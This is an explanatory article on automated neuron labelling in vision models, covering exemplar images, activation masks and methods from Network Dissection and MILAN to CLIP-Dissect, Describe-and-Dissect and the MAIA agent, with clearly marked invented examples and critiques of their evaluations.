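# Automated agents that label neurons in vision models

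## Neurons, exemplar images and labels

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output from it, such as the name of an object. The layers between input and output are made up of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number that depends on the image. Neuron labelling means writing a short description, or label, of what a neuron responds to, such as "dog" or "stripes". People use labels to check which cues a model relies on, look for biases and edit the model. The target model is the one whose neurons are being labelled.

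Target models can hold millions of neurons, too many to study by hand. The MIT CSAIL news article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives this as the reason for automating the work. The first automatic method, in 2017, picked each label from a fixed list of concepts. Since 2024, researchers have also used agents, in which a language model runs experiments on the neuron and revises the label as results come in.

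### Neurons and activations

In the simplest kind of neural network, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of −3.018 on the same inputs, so it outputs 0. A neuron "fires" when its output is high or, in stricter usage, above zero.

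A convolutional network applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the pattern it detects occurs. Some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid and call the whole grid a channel. In work on labelling, "neuron" or "unit" usually means the whole channel, because the filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears.

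A vision transformer has no such filters in its main layers. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer, mixing in information from other patches. A neuron here is one dimension of a layer, and studies differ in which layer they use. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, labelled units in the fully connected layers inside a transformer. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, took neurons from the encoder layer of one transformer and the normalisation layer of another, treating the output as a list of numbers with no spatial grid.

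To rank images, a labelling method reduces each image's map to one number, the neuron's activation, usually by taking the mean or the maximum. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean. The choice can change the ranking, because the maximum favours small, sharp responses while the mean favours patterns that fill the picture. For example, a 7 by 7 map that is zero except for a single value of 9.8 has a maximum of 9.8 and a mean of 0.2. A map with the value 1 everywhere has a maximum and a mean of 1, so it ranks lower by the maximum but higher by the mean.

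### Exemplars and masks

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start with a large set of photographs. A program runs every image through the target model, records the neuron's activation and keeps the few images with the highest activations, called exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues formally define the exemplar set as every input *x* whose activation *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold η, but because that set is too large to work with, they keep only the 15 images with the highest activations. Many studies draw their exemplars from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class.

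A photograph of a dog also contains a lawn, a fence and perhaps somebody's legs, so the photograph alone doesn't show which of these the neuron responded to. The activation map, enlarged to the size of the image, shows where the neuron responded, and the program can hide every region where the map is below a threshold. The part left visible is the mask. Hernandez and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the neuron's activations, which leaves only the strongest 1 per cent of its responses. The mask reduces the number of possible causes but doesn't identify the right one, because in the later layers of a network each position in the map depends on a wide area of the image.

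### The dog and the grass

A label is best read as a hypothesis. If "dog" is right, the neuron should activate strongly on new pictures of dogs and weakly on pictures without dogs. A label that only describes the exemplars has not passed this test.

In an invented example, a neuron's 15 exemplars from a dataset of 50,000 photographs all show dogs on grass, and the masks cover both the dog and the grass around its paws. The labels "dog" and "grass" both fit all 15. Closer study of the exemplars will not separate the two labels, because the dataset contains few dogs indoors and few lawns without a dog. Separating them requires new images on which the neuron would activate differently depending on which label is correct. The last row of the table contains control images, which are unrelated to either label and give the baseline.

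| Test images (invented data) | If "dog" is right | If "grass" is right | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | high | high | 8.2 |
| Dogs indoors | high | low | 7.6 |
| Empty lawns | low | high | 0.5 |
| Control images | low | low | 0.4 |

The neuron activates on dogs indoors but not on empty lawns, so "dog" remains a possible label and "grass" does not. If it had activated on neither, the right label would have been some combination of "dog" and "grass". Hernandez and colleagues show a real neuron like this in a scene-classification network. It activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby.

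Suppose the invented neuron also fires on trains, at about 5.9. The dataset has 2,000 photographs of dogs and 200 of trains, and every dog activates the neuron more than any train does. The first train appears at rank 2,001, far below the 15 exemplars. The tests in the table would probably miss the response to trains too. A random sample of 100 control images has only about a one-in-three chance of including a train, and a single train would raise the sample's mean by less than 0.06. To find the response, somebody has to look at individual images further down the ranking or happen to think of testing trains.

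A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives an early example, a unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes another in ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. This neuron activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, so a label based on its exemplar images would leave out the animals.

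It is less clear how much the lower activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng set the activation of each ResNet-50 neuron to zero, one neuron at a time, and measured how accuracy and loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.258 per cent of its total effect, the top tenth of all images for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent. Fifteen images are only 0.03 per cent of the dataset, so each exemplar has more than eight times the effect of the average image, but there are too few exemplars to make up much of the total. The measure adds up absolute changes, so many small changes on ordinary images accumulate instead of cancelling. This probably makes the lower activations look more important than they are.

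Cammarata and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors*, consider the same question for a single neuron in the same GoogLeNet architecture. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly. They doubt that the many near-zero responses reveal much about its role, and prefer to weight each response by its size. Weighted this way, clear and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the total, which they take as consistent with a real curve detector. Both studies still sample the whole range of activations rather than relying on the top images alone.

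### Presence, absence and cause

Testing the label "dog" means checking whether the neuron fires on dogs, whether it does not fire on anything else, and whether the dog is what makes it fire. Each check needs its own kind of evidence.

To test whether the neuron fires on dogs, an experimenter chooses pictures because they show dogs, regardless of activation, and includes many breeds, poses and settings. Testing whether it fires only on dogs requires pictures without dogs, including any that activate it strongly. The label "dog" does well on the first test but fails the second, because the invented neuron also fires on trains. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studies language models, combines the two requirements by saying that a neuron should activate on "all and only" the inputs that its explanation describes. The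 paper counts the two kinds of error separately.

Exemplar images are poor evidence for a label because the experimenter chose them for their high activations. If a neuron's 15 exemplars all show dogs on grass, "outdoor scene" describes them as well as "dog" does, even though the neuron does not activate on most outdoor scenes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that scoring a label only on highly activating inputs fails simple sanity checks.

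It is harder to establish what causes a neuron to fire. A neuron may fire on every dog in the dataset, and on nothing else, because of something that appears with dogs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit that at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images suggested that it responded to the texture of fur, and the dataset images that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Cammarata and colleagues found that some artificial curves, drawn without clocks, raised the activation of the neuron they studied to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, even though many of its top images contain clocks and the obvious label would be "clock".

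Drawing stimuli from scratch works for curves, but for dogs it is more practical to edit a photograph, changing one thing and leaving the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a generative model to remove the labelled concept from an image and then measure how far the activation drops. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes more detailed instructions for an agent, which is told to recolour an exemplar, blur the texture while keeping the silhouette, or crop to the suspected part, and then check whether the activation persists. For the invented neuron, replacing the dog on the sofa with a cushion might reduce the activation from 7.6 to 0.6, while changing the sofa's colour has no effect. That would be good evidence that something about the dog matters, but it would not show whether it is the fur, the face or the shape. It also assumes that the edit changed only the dog, which is not always true with image-editing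 models.

### What the labels are for

Showing that a concept activates a neuron does not show that the neuron affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses, and they test for use by changing a neuron's value and checking whether the output changes. Feucht and Bau recount a case in which a neuron did affect the output. When researchers set a "snow" unit in a scene classifier to zero, accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 per cent.

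To audit vision models, Hernandez and colleagues searched the neuron labels for words such as "face" and "nose". They compared models trained on ImageNet with all human faces blurred to ordinary models, and found 142 face-selective neurons in the blurred group and 213 in the ordinary one. Blurring had reduced the number of such neurons but not eliminated them, and a few seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces.

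To test editing, they trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the class name written in a corner. The writing was a spurious cue, because it matched the right answer in training but had nothing to do with the object. On test pictures with random words in the corner, the classifier reached 58.8 per cent accuracy, and deleting 13 neurons with labels about text raised that by 4.9 percentage points. If a label is incomplete, deleting the neuron can have unintended effects. For example, deleting the invented "dog" neuron to stop a model relying on dogs could also damage its recognition of trains.

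### Models that run the tests

Two kinds of generative model make it possible to automate this process. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Given the masked exemplars and a prompt asking what they have in common, it can write "dogs on grass". A text-to-image model generates an image from a prompt such as "a dog asleep on a sofa", so it can supply test images that the dataset lacks. Kopf and colleagues found that four ImageNet classifiers responded to generated images much as they did to photographs, with slightly higher activations on the generated ones.

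Neither model is an agent on its own. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent as a language model that receives a high-level goal and can call external tools to reach it. The paper's system, MAIA, applies this idea to vision models. In this type of interpretability agent, a VLM called the backbone chooses images to test, runs them through the target model, reads the activations and masks, and then chooses more images. For the invented neuron, it might test dogs indoors and empty lawns, get activations of 7.6 and 0.5, and drop "grass". Whether it then finds the trains depends on which images it chooses next, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will test for them.

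One-pass labelling names the neuron from a fixed set of exemplar images and runs no experiments afterwards that could change the name.

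## Labels from concept lists and trained captioners, 2017 to 2022

The one-pass methods that came before agents differ mainly in where they get the words for their labels. In 2017, the words came from a list of concepts that people had outlined in photographs. By 2022, they came from a trained captioning model or a list of ordinary English words.

### Matching activation maps to outlined concepts

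The first automatic method depends on images in which people have already marked concepts and their locations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which labels most concepts at the pixel level. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

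To label a neuron, a program runs every Broden image through the target model. It finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the neuron's responses exceed, counting every position in every image. The region above this threshold is the neuron's mask. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of the neuron's mask and the concept's mask across the dataset:

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

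Here *M*(*x*) is the neuron's mask on image *x*, *L*(*x*) is the region labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The sums include only images that have some label of the same type as the concept, such as a texture or an object part. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, they label the neuron with the one that has the highest IoU.

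The invented neuron from the previous section, for example, had a dataset of 50,000 photographs, 2,000 with dogs and 200 with trains. Suppose that each dog or train fills a quarter of its photograph and that grass covers 5 per cent of the whole dataset. The neuron's mask covers 500 of every 100,000 pixels.

| Concept (invented data) | Pixels with the concept | Shared with the mask | In either | IoU |
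|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 5,000 | 150 | 5,350 | 0.03 |
| Train | 100 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The neuron gets the label "dog". "Grass" scores below the cut-off, although 30 per cent of the mask lies on grass. The neuron also responds to trains, but "train" scores zero because that response stays below the threshold.

The example also shows why the cut-off is so low. Even if the whole mask lay on grass, the IoU for "grass" would be only 500/5,000, or 0.10, because the mask has a fixed size and grass covers ten times as many pixels. The score therefore depends on both the neuron and how common the concept is. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, the best detectors for buses and airplanes scored above 0.25.

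To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise scenes. They showed crowd workers 15 images per neuron, with the responding regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the 194 of 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer whose descriptions people had already agreed on, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones. Zhou and colleagues report that, in the last layer, workers accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for objects but only 39 per cent of those for textures, compared with 96 per cent of the human labels for textures.

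Labelling single neurons makes sense only if they match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. Bau and colleagues found evidence that single neurons do match better, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. When they replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures that together carried the same information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The mixtures were still about as useful for classification. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on such mixtures, the classifier reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, against 51.9 per cent with the original neurons.

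The method's main limit is its closed vocabulary. If a neuron responds to something outside Broden, it gets a low score or the wrong label, and adding a concept means outlining it in more images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reduced this work by using a segmentation model to outline concepts automatically. This raised the number of concepts to 1,825, but the list was still closed because the model can outline only the concepts it has learned.

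The 2020 study also tested a scene classifier's neuron that had been labelled "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. The researchers ran the classifier on ImageNet photographs, which it had not seen in training, and counted an image as an airplane whenever the neuron's peak activation was above 23.4. This rule reached 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A neuron with a low IoU can therefore be a fairly good detector, probably because a late layer's coarse activation map fits an object's outline badly even when the neuron fires on the right images.

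They also set the 20 neurons most important for "ski resort" to zero, which cut accuracy on that class from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent.

### Formulas instead of single words

Even with a long list, one word can be too narrow. Network Dissection gave the label "bullring" to a neuron in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, that responded to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score but allowed labels to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their formula for this neuron joins "bullring" to pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excludes football fields. The IoU rose from 0.05 for the single word to 0.17 for a formula of ten concepts.

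Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts to combine. If each new concept can join a formula through OR, AND or AND NOT, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts, far too many to score for every neuron, so they used beam search. The program scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with every other concept, scores the results and again keeps ten, repeating until the formulas reach a maximum length. Each round requires scoring roughly 33,000 formulas. Beam search can miss the best long formula if that formula begins with a short one the program has already dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaced beam search with a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU.

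Across the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The share of labels that belonged to just one neuron rose from 42 per cent with single concepts, when 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", to 97 per cent with three concepts. Some of the rise in IoU comes from the method itself, because a search that allows longer formulas also includes the shorter ones and can hardly end with a worse fit. Mu and Andreas did not measure whether the longer formulas fitted a separate set of images better.

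The formulas made polysemantic neurons easier to find. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69 per cent described a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent included at least some unrelated concepts. Sometimes they had to identify a shared feature that the formula did not name. For example, the things listed in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks.

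Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to design images that would change the model's prediction. One neuron with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto", both in this model and in several other scene classifiers. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". These edits resemble the experiments that agents would later run, but Mu and Andreas planned them by hand, measured the model's prediction rather than the neuron's activation, and did not use the results to correct the formulas.

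A formula would still miss the trains in the invented example. Changing "dog" to "dog OR train" adds 100 pixels to the union and none to the overlap, so the IoU falls from 0.25 to 0.23 and the search keeps "dog". This happens because the threshold discards all but the strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addressed this by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and searching for a formula in each.

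The need for outlined images also remained, and Kopf and colleagues point out that this made both methods suitable mainly for convolutional neurons. The formulas could not describe spatial relations either. AND requires two labels on the same pixel, so it cannot express "grass near animals", where the grass is next to the animal.

### Captions learned from annotators

Ordinary sentences can describe such relations. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, which writes a short caption for each neuron and later served as a baseline for MAIA. To train it, Hernandez and colleagues needed example captions for neurons. Existing caption datasets describe the scene in a single image, but a neuron's label has to describe what certain regions of many images have in common.

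The MILANNOTATIONS dataset contains about 60,000 annotations of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer. For each neuron, three crowd workers viewed the 15 masked exemplars and each summarized the highlighted regions in one sentence.

MILAN uses two models trained on these annotations. The first, a captioner, estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would write the description *d* after seeing the exemplar set *E*. In the captioner, an image classifier turns each exemplar into a list of numbers, weighted towards the region where the neuron responded, and a second network uses all 15 lists to write a caption word by word. The other model, a language model trained only on the text of the annotations, estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would write *d* for a neuron chosen at random.

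Choosing the caption with the highest *p*(*d* | *E*) would favour vague wording, because a phrase such as "animals" is a safe description of many exemplar sets. MILAN therefore looks for the caption with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the exemplars:

pmi(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 for the invented neuron and "dogs on grass" a probability of 0.04. If people write "animals" for one neuron in 20, that caption's *p*(*d*) is 0.05 and its PMI is log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. If they write "dogs on grass" for one neuron in 2,500, its PMI is log(0.04/0.0004), or 4.61. The generic caption scores lower because it was already likely before anyone looked at the exemplars.

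The full penalty produced clumsy sentences because it also counted against common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied log *p*(*d*) by 0.2 and applied the score only to 50 candidate captions from a beam search on the captioner. With this weight, "dogs on grass" still scores higher in the example, but only slightly, at −1.65 compared with −1.70.

MILAN was tested by training it on all the annotated models except one and comparing its captions for the excluded model with those people had written. The comparison used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and is highest when they match.

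| Held-out model | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN adds PMI to the captioner, and this improved results on all four models, though only slightly on the last. MILAN also generalized to a new type of network, scoring 0.34 on the vision transformer after training only on convolutional models.

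The comparison with the older methods is less informative. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores of Compositional Explanations to its smaller vocabulary and complicated formulas. The measure also favours MILAN, which was trained on sentences written under the same instructions as the reference sentences used to judge it. The reference sentences are a loose standard, because different people's descriptions of the same neuron had an average BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the model. Progress on this measure was slow afterwards. *DeViL* (2023), a captioner trained on the same annotations, averaged 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN.

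Some of MILAN's errors came from concepts that were rare or absent in its training data. It described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns", and one for a mixture of yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes". In another case, it wrote "athletes" where the highlighted region showed the crowd. Its captions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for captions written by people.

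The larger problem is that the scores compare a caption with what people wrote about the same 15 images. If the annotators all wrote "dogs on grass" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, MILAN would get a perfect score for repeating their mistake. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, and say such a tool should really be judged by whether people can act on its output, as in their auditing and editing experiments. They also tested one caption on new images, much as Mu and Andreas had. MILAN had described a neuron as responding to both animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced the class "amphibian". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier's answer became "amphibian".

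### Words ranked by an image-text model

MILAN had no fixed word list, but it needed 60,000 human annotations, and extending it to very different images would probably require more. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) required no new annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to give an image and its matching text similar lists, so multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how well the image and text match.

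CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron using any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP to score every image against every word, then runs the same images through the target model and records the neuron's mean activation on each. The label is the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

The definition of a match makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output layer of ResNet-50, where the right label is known because each neuron stands for one ImageNet class. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, found the right one for only 15.9 per cent of the neurons. They suggest that it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Their best measure, SoftWPMI, reached 95 per cent. For a word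 *t* it is

Σ log[1 + *m*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the image's weight as an exemplar. An image with weight 0 adds log 1, which is nothing, and an image with weight 1 adds log *p*(*t* | *x*). In practice the weight falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The second term is a penalty like MILAN's. It lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other neurons in the layer, and here λ is 1 instead of 0.2.

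The 95 per cent result is unusually favourable, because the right answer was always on the list and training had tied each neuron to one class. With the list of 20,000 common words, CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same neurons had an average similarity of 0.53 to the class name, where 1 is an exact match. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.30 and MILAN's 0.28. In a scene classifier, with both methods limited to Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of the output neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent.

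It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN, more than 4 hours for Network Dissection and more than 14 hours for Compositional Explanations.

Hidden neurons had no known correct label, so two evaluators judged whether each label matched the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. Counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average over 500 random neurons was 0.655. In a later study, crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average and randomly chosen words 2.61. The high score for random words suggests that some workers were too generous.

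Oikarinen and Weng also compared the methods' labels by eye and found MILAN's often too generic. For example, one version of MILAN labelled a neuron for buses "vehicles". PMI was meant to prevent this but did not, perhaps partly because the penalty had a low weight of 0.2. The comparison is informal, since they were judging a rival to their own method.

CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that is missing from its images, which a method that needs outlined examples of each concept cannot do. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons in ResNet-50's output layer and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Apparently, pictures of other things resembled the missing animals enough for CLIP and the neuron to respond to them similarly.

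The labels still describe only the highest-ranked images. Oikarinen and Weng found that images in the top 0.1 per cent usually fitted the label, but many in the top 1 and 5 per cent showed quite different things. SoftWPMI uses only the top 100 images, so it would miss the trains in the invented example.

CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a neuron responds, which leads to errors in the early layers of a network. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Testing these neurons on images of a striped shirt and a blue wall would help to show what they detect, but CLIP-Dissect has no step for finding such images after it chooses a label.

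## Pretrained language models begin to name and test units, 2023 to early 2024

From 2023, researchers replaced captioners trained on annotated neurons with general pretrained models. These models could already caption a photograph or summarise a list of captions, so researchers no longer had to collect new neuron labels. In the same year, an MIT-led group let a language model choose which experiments to run on unknown functions, though these functions took words and numbers rather than images.

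### Contrasting images from the dataset

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. The method searches an existing dataset for images that could separate labels such as "zebra" and "stripes". They applied it mainly to the final layer of self-supervised models, which learn from images without class names.

For each neuron, the program collects the ImageNet validation images with activations above a threshold. It crops each one to the region that contributes most to the activation, using GradCAM, a gradient-based method. CLIP then compares the crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, and picks the five closest.

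The program splits the captions into words and short phrases and drops uninformative ones such as "photo". For each exemplar, it finds the captions that contain a given word and takes their highest CLIP similarity, or zero if no caption contains it. The word's score is the average of these values over all exemplars. If "shaggy" appeared in captions for seven of ten exemplars, with a highest similarity of 0.4 for each, its score would be 0.28.

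Next, the program looks for contrasting images that activate the neuron less than average but affect the other neurons in the layer much as the exemplars do. It captions these images too and deletes the resulting words from the list. One neuron's exemplars showed komondors, dogs with long corded coats, and the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). Both words also came up for the contrasting images, so the program deleted them, leaving "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

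For the invented dog neuron, this step would remove "grass" only if the dataset had suitable pictures of lawns without dogs, and it has few. In one of the paper's examples, the search found no contrasting images. Methods that revise a label over several rounds used contrasting images again in 2026.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare FALCON's words for 115 neurons with labels from MILAN and Network Dissection. The workers chose FALCON's 86.4 per cent of the time, MILAN's 13.5 per cent and Network Dissection's 0.1 per cent. However, the workers had to pick the words that fitted the exemplars but not the contrasting images, and only FALCON had used the contrasting images to choose its words.

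In another study, workers saw six words per neuron and judged 95 per cent of the top-ranked words relevant, and 84 per cent of all the words. The paper reports that the top five words included 85 per cent of the relevant ones. This is little evidence of how good the ranking is, because five words picked at random from the six would include about 83 per cent of the relevant ones on average.

These results cover only the easier neurons, because FALCON requires more than ten images above the activation threshold and only about a fifth of neurons met this condition. Many neurons activated on images with no obvious common theme, but the images that activated a pair of neurons often had a clearer one. In a model called DINO, one neuron responded to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activated both showed morels. Requiring two neurons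 to fire probably makes any set of images more uniform, so clearer labels for pairs do not by themselves show that pairs are the right unit to study.

### Generated images to choose between labels

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) proposed Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which labels neurons with phrases instead of lists of words and tests those phrases on new images. It uses only existing models, without training any.

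The first step crops the most active regions out of the highest-ranked images and adds the crops to the dataset, so the exemplars are chosen from both crops and whole images. For a neuron in an early layer of ResNet-50, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues consider "aquatic" the better description, but it may be worse, since a neuron in such an early layer could well respond to blue things of any kind.

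In the second step, BLIP, a captioning model, describes each exemplar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, shortens the captions and writes five candidate labels, each meant to cover what most of the captions have in common.

In the third step, the program chooses among the five candidates. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates ten images for each, and the program ranks all 50 images by how strongly they activate the neuron. It then averages the squares of each candidate's five best ranks, so a lower score is better. Ranks of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, for example, give (1 + 4 + 16 + 25 + 64)/5 = 22. The best candidate gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The program multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the exemplars, and chooses the candidate with the highest product.

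For the invented neuron, this test would rule out "grass", because generated lawns would barely activate it. But "dogs on grass" would probably beat "dog", since its generated images would activate the neuron slightly more and look more like the exemplars, and the test does not penalise a label for being too narrow. It would also miss the trains, because no exemplar shows one and the language model writes no new candidates after seeing the activations.

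Bai and colleagues ran a crowd study on 800 neurons from ResNet-50 and 200 from ResNet-18. For each neuron, three workers saw its ten highest-ranked images, rated four labels from 1 to 5 and chose the best.

| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
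| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

DnD's lead is large, but the images came from its own ranking by mean activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. They also discarded the 27 per cent of responses in which the worker's choice of best label contradicted their own ratings.

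The generated images contributed little to these ratings. In a separate test on 200 neurons, raters gave the full method 3.97 and a version without the third step 3.84, with no difference in the first layer. The test may understate the step's value, because raters compared the labels only with the exemplars. For the invented neuron, replacing "grass" with "dog" might not change the rating.

For the output neurons of ResNet-50, DnD's labels had an average similarity of 0.46 to the class name, compared with 0.28 for MILAN. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because its word list can contain the correct class name. CLIP-Dissect had earlier scored 0.53, apparently on the same measure.

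Bai and colleagues also found a serious problem with testing labels against MILAN's human annotations. On 103 neurons whose annotators had agreed relatively well, labelling every neuron "depictions" gave a higher average score than DnD, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect on all three measures of text similarity. The annotations differed so much that a vague word matched them best on average. This casts doubt on small differences between captioners in earlier comparisons that used the same annotations.

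DnD's labels also became vague when a neuron had no single clear theme. DnD labeled one such neuron "patterned items", and its label for another neuron, which seemed to detect animal ears, left out the ears and added "resting". Because the language model receives captions rather than images, a visual pattern missing from BLIP's captions cannot appear in the label. DnD took about 39 seconds per neuron, or roughly 22 hours for a layer of 2,048 neurons.

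An experiment on a satellite-image classifier shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from such labels. DnD gave labels about fishing to 42 per cent of the neurons in a late layer, and deleting those neurons left accuracy unchanged at 95.26 per cent. Deleting the 30 per cent with labels about pink or purple cut accuracy to 24.33 per cent. Bai and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied on a spurious colour cue. The result shows that these neurons matter, but not that they contribute information about colour, especially as DnD had also used ordinary photographs to label them.

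### Errors in confident explanations

Researchers were using a similar approach on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. According to OpenAI's summary, which AI Singapore (2024) republished under the same title, most explanations scored poorly, but scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the activations.

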